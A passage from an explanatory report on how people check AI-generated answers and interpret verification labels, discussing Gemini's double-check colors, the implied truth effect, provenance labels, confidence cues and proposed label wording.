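| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Lower with PaperTrail | Not measured | No significant difference in clicks |

Only the clickable sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues led people to accept more correct answers than they did when shown an answer alone. Retrieved passages helped people catch more errors than explanations did, but also led them to reject more correct answers. Clickable sources and retrieved passages both gave people text from outside the model that could contradict its answer. Whether people said they trusted the answers more or less did not reliably show whether they judged them correctly.

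### Checking when the stakes are real

Most of these participants received a few dollars regardless of how well they did. Someone with more at stake, such as a person deciding whether to take a medicine, may check far more carefully. In a survey of 1,000 US users of AI by Warren and colleagues, 39% said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check answers. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that professionals who care about their data may be less willing to accept a model's explanation.

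Records of ordinary use, however, suggest that experiments don't generally understate how often people check sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyzed a month of browsing by a representative panel of 900 people in the US. They clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews, far less often than participants opened links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a finding, apparently from the same panel, that people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. The searches that produce summaries may differ from the others, so the summaries may not have caused the whole gap.

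These figures don't include some kinds of checking. In the survey, the most common way to verify an answer was to look for more information online, which people can do without opening the cited links. About 95% of respondents said they verified answers at least some of the time but not always. People could check this often and still click very few links if most searches are trivial, though they may also exaggerate how often they check. The browsing data don't show whether people click more when they search for something important.

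People can also be content with answers they haven't checked. In the user study from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot platform. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4, even for systems with less accurate references.

People with a professional stake in the result do not always check sources either. Several expert reviewers read each of the NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero later found invented references. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports that reviewers overlook citations because they lack the time or expertise to check them.

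The objection may still be right about decisions with serious personal consequences. Warren and colleagues varied the stakes of the topic, and participants rated medical answers as less accurate than the others, but the screenshots gave them no sources to open. None of the six experiments varied what participants themselves stood to gain or lose, for instance by paying some of them a large bonus for correct judgments, so we can't tell from them how much more people would check if they had more at stake. Higher stakes would probably make people more careful, and more selective about what they check. Some of the reviewers wanted to verify the citations most important to a paper's argument themselves and leave the rest to AI, but they doubted that its verdicts would be reliable.

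## How people read "unverified", "not found" and unmarked text

A checker can distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones but show both in the same color. Readers also draw conclusions from unlabeled text. Most experiments on this used news headlines or images, so applying their results to AI answers involves some guesswork.

### Google's double-check colors

In September 2023, Google began letting users double-check the answers of its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini. Pinsky explains in *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (2023) that the user clicks a button and the system looks for web content that supports the answer. It then colors some sentences green or orange and leaves the rest unmarked. The table combines the explanations of these markings in Wolber's *Google Bard Gets Expanded Search and Share Features* (2023) and Nerdschalk's *How to Double-Check Bard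 Responses With Google Search Using Google It V2*, and adds the relation between evidence and claim that is closest to each marking.

| Color | What the search found | Closest relation |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Similar content | Supported |
| Orange | Content that differs | Contradicted |
| Orange | No relevant content | Unsupported |
| None | Too little information to evaluate the statement | Unsupported |
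| None | Nothing to check, because the text makes no factual claim | None |

The match is rough even for green, since a page can resemble a sentence without implying it. Orange is a bigger problem because Google uses it both for sentences that a page contradicts and for sentences on which it found nothing relevant. Suppose 20 sentences are orange, 5 for the first reason and 15 for the second. If the 5 contradicted sentences are false and 12 of the other 15 are true, a user who deletes everything in orange loses 12 true sentences to remove 8 false ones.

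Unsupported claims appear in two ways, as orange text and as unmarked text. The explanations don't make clear how the system decides between "no relevant content" and "too little information", so a reader can't tell whether an unmarked factual sentence is any safer to rely on than an orange one.

Clicking an orange sentence gives some of the information that the color leaves out. Wolber reports that the system then either links to a page with differing data or suggests further research. People who have asked for a double-check may be more willing to click than ordinary users, who rarely open sources, but anyone who looks only at the colors won't know which of the two applies.

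Published explanations of the feature also often miss the difference between a claim the search contradicted and one it found nothing about. Platformer's article on the launch, *How Google taught AI to doubt itself*, describes orange (which it calls brown) as marking text whose origin Bard doesn't know, and which is therefore "a likely mistake". Its example is a sentence crediting Radiohead with nine Brit Awards. "Mistake" was the right word there, because Google's search had found contradicting information and the band has never won a Brit Award. It would not have been the right word if the search had found nothing about the awards. Jack Krawczyk, a Google product director, told Platformer that this may be the first language model that "admits it has made a mistake", a description that also fits only the contradicted sentences.

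Thoughts Brewing's *Gemini's Double-Check Response* (2026), a video tutorial from May, explains that orange marks a statement when the search finds a page that differs from or contradicts it, but doesn't mention searches that find nothing. Unless Google has narrowed the label since 2023, people who learn the colors from this tutorial will mistake missing evidence for contradiction. In *How Do We Know The AI Isn't Making Stuff Up?*, Berghoff (2026) describes teaching the feature to school freshmen after one asked how to tell which parts of an AI's answer it had made up. The colors don't show which parts are made up, because a sentence with no match on the web may be true.

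The tutorial shows that the feature still existed in May 2026. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the Gemini app do not mention its removal through the end of July. A separate "Sources" button lists pages but does not evaluate sentences. It began to reach users in April 2025, according to Android Authority (2025).

Microsoft's entry *Google Gemini*, in a collection of design examples, presents the colors as a way to show how well a system performs. There is little evidence that they do this for readers. Li and Aral found that similar highlighting slightly lowered trust, but this doesn't show what people thought orange meant.

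### The implied truth effect

A warning on some statements can make people believe the others more. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began attaching warnings to stories fact-checkers had disputed. But false stories are much easier to write than to check, so most never get a warning. A reader who sees a story without one can't tell whether fact-checkers approved it or never looked at it.

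Pennycook and colleagues show that a reader who follows Bayes' theorem should believe such a headline more than if the site used no warnings at all. Let p be the reader's initial probability that a headline is true, q the probability that fact-checkers have checked it, and e the probability that they get it wrong if they do. In a simple version of the model, in which q and e are the same for true and false headlines, a headline can lack a warning in two ways:

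- It is true, and the checkers did not wrongly flag it. The probability of this is p(1 − qe).
- It is false, and the checkers did not correctly flag it. The probability of this is (1 − p)(1 − q(1 − e)).

Dividing one by the other gives the new odds:

odds without a warning = initial odds × (1 − qe) / (1 − q(1 − e))

The fraction is greater than 1 whenever q is above zero and the checkers are right more often than wrong (e below 0.5). If the checkers make no mistakes and p is 0.5, the probability that an unmarked headline is true rises to 53% if they check a tenth of all headlines, 67% if they check half, and 91% if they check nine-tenths. The absence of a warning is therefore evidence that a headline is true, just as the absence of a train from a timetable is evidence that it doesn't run. Readers who reason this way are mistaken only if they overestimate q.

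If checkers also mark the headlines they find to be true, an unmarked headline is one nobody has checked. True and false headlines both go unchecked with probability 1 − q, so the fraction becomes (1 − q) / (1 − q), or 1, and the missing label no longer changes the odds.

Pennycook and colleagues tested these predictions in two experiments. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines, laid out like Facebook posts. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw six of the false headlines marked "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The warnings modestly lowered belief in those six and slightly raised belief in the unmarked headlines.

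The second experiment, with 1,568 people, used a plainer "FALSE" label and asked which headlines people would consider sharing. A third group also saw "TRUE" labels on some of the true headlines. The table shows the share of false headlines that people would consider sharing, as reported in *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news* (Dizikes, 2020).

| Labels in use | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without a warning |
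|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" | 13.7% | 26.9% |

When "FALSE" was the only label used, a warning lowered sharing by 13.7 percentage points, and the lack of one raised it by 6.4. If those effects stayed the same size, warnings would reduce total sharing of false headlines only if checkers labeled at least 32% of them (6.4 / (13.7 + 6.4)). The second effect would probably shrink if warnings were rare, because readers would have less reason to think anyone had checked the rest. Still, a site that labels only a few false stories can't assume its warnings reduce that total.

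Adding "TRUE" labels removed the problem, and people became slightly less willing to share unmarked false headlines than when there were no labels at all. Many participants who saw only warnings said they thought the unmarked headlines had passed a check, and far fewer thought so among those who saw both kinds of label. This supports the remedy and also the explanation that this belief caused the problem. The participants came from an online work platform and only said what they would share, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real social media.

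The effect plausibly extends to AI answers, though this is an inference. People using a detector that highlights only ungrounded text, such as Microsoft's, are in a similar position to the group that saw only "FALSE" labels. The effect could be stronger than for news, because a person who has asked a system to check an answer has good reason to think that it checked every sentence. Google's green highlighting should reduce the effect, since it marks the sentences that passed.

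### Missing labels and incomplete records on images

A similar effect appeared in a later study of labels that identify AI-generated images. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge news posts. The claims were true or false, and each came with an image made by a person or by AI. Labels on the AI images had three effects:

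- People believed false claims with labeled AI images less.
- They believed false claims with human-made images more.
- They were more hesitant to believe true claims with labeled AI images.

The second result is the closest to the implied truth effect. The missing label correctly indicated that AI had not made the image, but the claim beside it could still be false, since an old photograph can illustrate a false story. In the headline experiments, readers couldn't know whether anyone had checked an unmarked item. Here, the missing label misled people even when it was accurate, because they took it as a sign that the claim was true.

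Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite a study by Hoes and colleagues that found the opposite side effect. Three strategies against misinformation reduced belief in false information but also made people more suspicious of authentic information. The study did not test warnings on a subset of headlines, so it isn't a failed replication of Pennycook and colleagues' work.

Incomplete records of an image's origin can also have this effect. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) studied content credentials, which are signed records in a file that show who made an image or video and how it was edited. They used the C2PA standard, developed by software companies and news organizations. In the study, 595 people in the US and UK rated posts in an imitation Twitter feed, then rated the same posts again with content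 credentials added.

The records often helped people doubt deceptive media, especially images assembled from several others. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, people trusted the post less and considered its claims less accurate than when the record was complete and valid. In some cases they stopped believing honest posts. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content.

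An incomplete record is a weak reason to disbelieve a photograph. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that taking a screenshot removes the credentials, and that sharing an image through a platform that doesn't support them can remove them too. A record can therefore disappear without anyone trying to deceive. An invalid record is more suspicious, because someone may have changed the file after signing, but it still doesn't contradict the claim in the post.

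Applying this to AI answers is again an inference. A claim is like a photograph with a gap in its record when a search finds no source for it, and readers may doubt both more than they should. Feng and colleagues also varied the terms and design of the indicators and found no significant differences, so better wording may help less than designers hope.

### What "confidence" means to readers

Instead of reporting what a search found, a chatbot can show how confident it is. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 about such labels before running their experiment with screenshots. The interviewees all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood "85% confident" in several ways:

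- The answer has an 85% chance of being right.
- About 85% of the answer is right.
- About 85% of the answer comes from the cited source.
- The system has already verified the answer.

Several interviewees moved from one meaning to another during the interview. The differences matter because someone who thinks 85% of an answer is right will expect a mistake, while someone who thinks the system has already verified it may not look for one. One interviewee said that if the AI was very confident, it must have double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Under the third meaning, a faithful copy of the blog post about the hot-dog-eating championship would score 100%.

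In the survey of 1,000 US users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked answers. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they assumed AI answers were accurate unless proven otherwise, so they had no clear default assumption about unlabeled text.

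In one version of the experiment with 5,151 people, the chatbot expressed its confidence in words, next to source icons. Its low-confidence wording depended on the subject. For houseplant advice, it said "Not many sources list these same instructions" and suggested double-checking. For a physics calculation, it mentioned possible disagreement "in the math world", and for a drug dose, it warned that not all the sources it had checked agreed.

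The houseplant wording describes thin support, while the drug wording describes a conflict between sources. The experiment can't show whether people respond differently to the two, because any difference could be due to the topic. Low-confidence cues lowered accuracy ratings by about the same amount for all three topics, but this is little evidence that people treat thin support and conflict alike, because about three-quarters of the people who saw a confidence cue saw a label, a bubble or a percentage without any such wording.

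Before participants learned whether the answer was right, the display had small effects. When people rated whether they had enough information to evaluate the answer, source icons with confidence wording scored highest, at 3.50 out of 5, and a confidence bubble scored lowest, at 3.34. Plain "high" or "low" labels produced the most trust and percentages the least, although most interviewees had preferred percentages.

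The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points if it was and fell by 1.42 if it wasn't, and the type of display no longer made a significant difference. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence cue and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are particularly damaging, and suggest that cautious labels may be preferable. However, the high-confidence cues had raised ratings beforehand, so part of the larger fall may reflect the higher starting point. Cautious labels may also lead people to reject correct answers, which the experiment did not measure.

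### Hiding or highlighting doubtful text

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), whom Warren and colleagues cite, found the same drawback in another experiment. Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. One would expect this if readers treat "uncertain" as "wrong".

Highlighting can raise trust. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) tested six ways of showing how factual the parts of an answer were, and participants trusted the model more with every design than with a plain answer. Those who had first considered the answer inaccurate raised their trust after seeing the scores, while those who had considered it accurate lowered theirs. The scores may have corrected both groups' first impressions, but some of the change may have happened anyway, because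 extreme first ratings tend to move toward the middle on a second rating.

A system can also delete doubtful text. Do and Geyer compared the two approaches in *Hide or Highlight* (2025), and Warren and colleagues cite their work as showing that removing factually incorrect information can increase trust. If the deleted text is false, the increase is deserved. But a checker that deletes every unsupported claim will also delete true ones, and users won't know anything is missing.

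Deleting doubtful statements may also strengthen the implied truth effect, because users who know about the deletions have reason to think that everything left has passed a check. Neither line of research tested deletion and the implied truth effect together.

### Wording that separates silence from contradiction

None of these studies directly compares "no source found" with "contradicted by a source" in AI answers. Google's orange highlighting combined the two, Warren and colleagues changed the wording along with the subject, and the others studied headlines, images or general doubt. A direct test would show people the same AI-written claims, some true and some false, under each label and measure how often they accepted them and how often they looked for more evidence.

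Until someone runs that test, the wording of labels rests on weaker evidence. The interviews give a fairly direct reason to report what the search found instead of a level of confidence. The reasons for two other practices are inferences. The headline experiments suggest labeling both claims that passed and claims that nobody checked, and the provenance records suggest warning readers that missing evidence doesn't mean "false".

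In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people read long AI-written answers. The readers first had to locate the doubtful part, then work out what was wrong with it, and then decide what to do. Doubts could concern a single word, a whole paragraph or the link between two statements. They built an interface that points to the doubtful part, explains the problem and suggests a response. In a test with 18 people, it made verification more efficient and less demanding than plain confidence cues did. The interface also sorts problems by priority, so the gain may not come from the explanations, but the result supports attaching a label to specific words and giving a reason.

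The table applies these points to the claim that the Lyon office opened in 2019. Nobody has tested these exact labels.

| Result of the check | Suggested label |
|---|---|
| A source supports the claim | "Source agrees: the annual report gives March 2019." |
| A source contradicts the claim | "Source disagrees: the annual report gives February 2020." |
| Sources conflict | "Sources disagree: the annual report gives 2019, the office directory 2020." |
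| The search found nothing | "No source found in the press releases from 2018 to 2020. The claim may still be true." |
| The search failed | "Could not check: the annual report would not open." |
| No search took place | "Not checked." |

"Unverified" could describe any of the last three rows, so the reader can't tell whether to search elsewhere, reopen a file or start a first search. "Not found" is nearly as vague, because it can mean that the search found no source or that a cited source does not exist. Labels such as "likely hallucinated", which one reference checker gives to works missing from its database, go further and suggest that the work is invented. "Source agrees" is safer than "verified" or "true", since the source may be wrong. In the headline experiment, the stories labelled "TRUE" were true, but an AI checker can't guarantee that.

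The sentence "The claim may still be true" is suitable only if the source could easily have left the claim out. For a fee missing from a bank's complete list, a better label is "Not on the bank's list, which covers all checking-account fees". An operator who has tested the checker on similar claims could also report the result as a count, such as "Of 100 claims like this, about 80 were true", which is less ambiguous than "80% confident".

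The colors should follow the same distinctions. If "Source disagrees" and "No source found" are both orange, people who don't read the labels will again treat them as the same. A strong color for contradictions and a neutral one for missing evidence would probably work better, though this too is untested.

An answer may contain dozens of claims, so labeling every one could overwhelm readers. A system could show contradictions in full and use small marks for the rest, with a line at the top such as "30 claims: 22 supported, 2 contradicted, 4 with no source found, 2 not checked". Dropping the small marks would save space, but the two unchecked claims would look as if they had been checked and supported.
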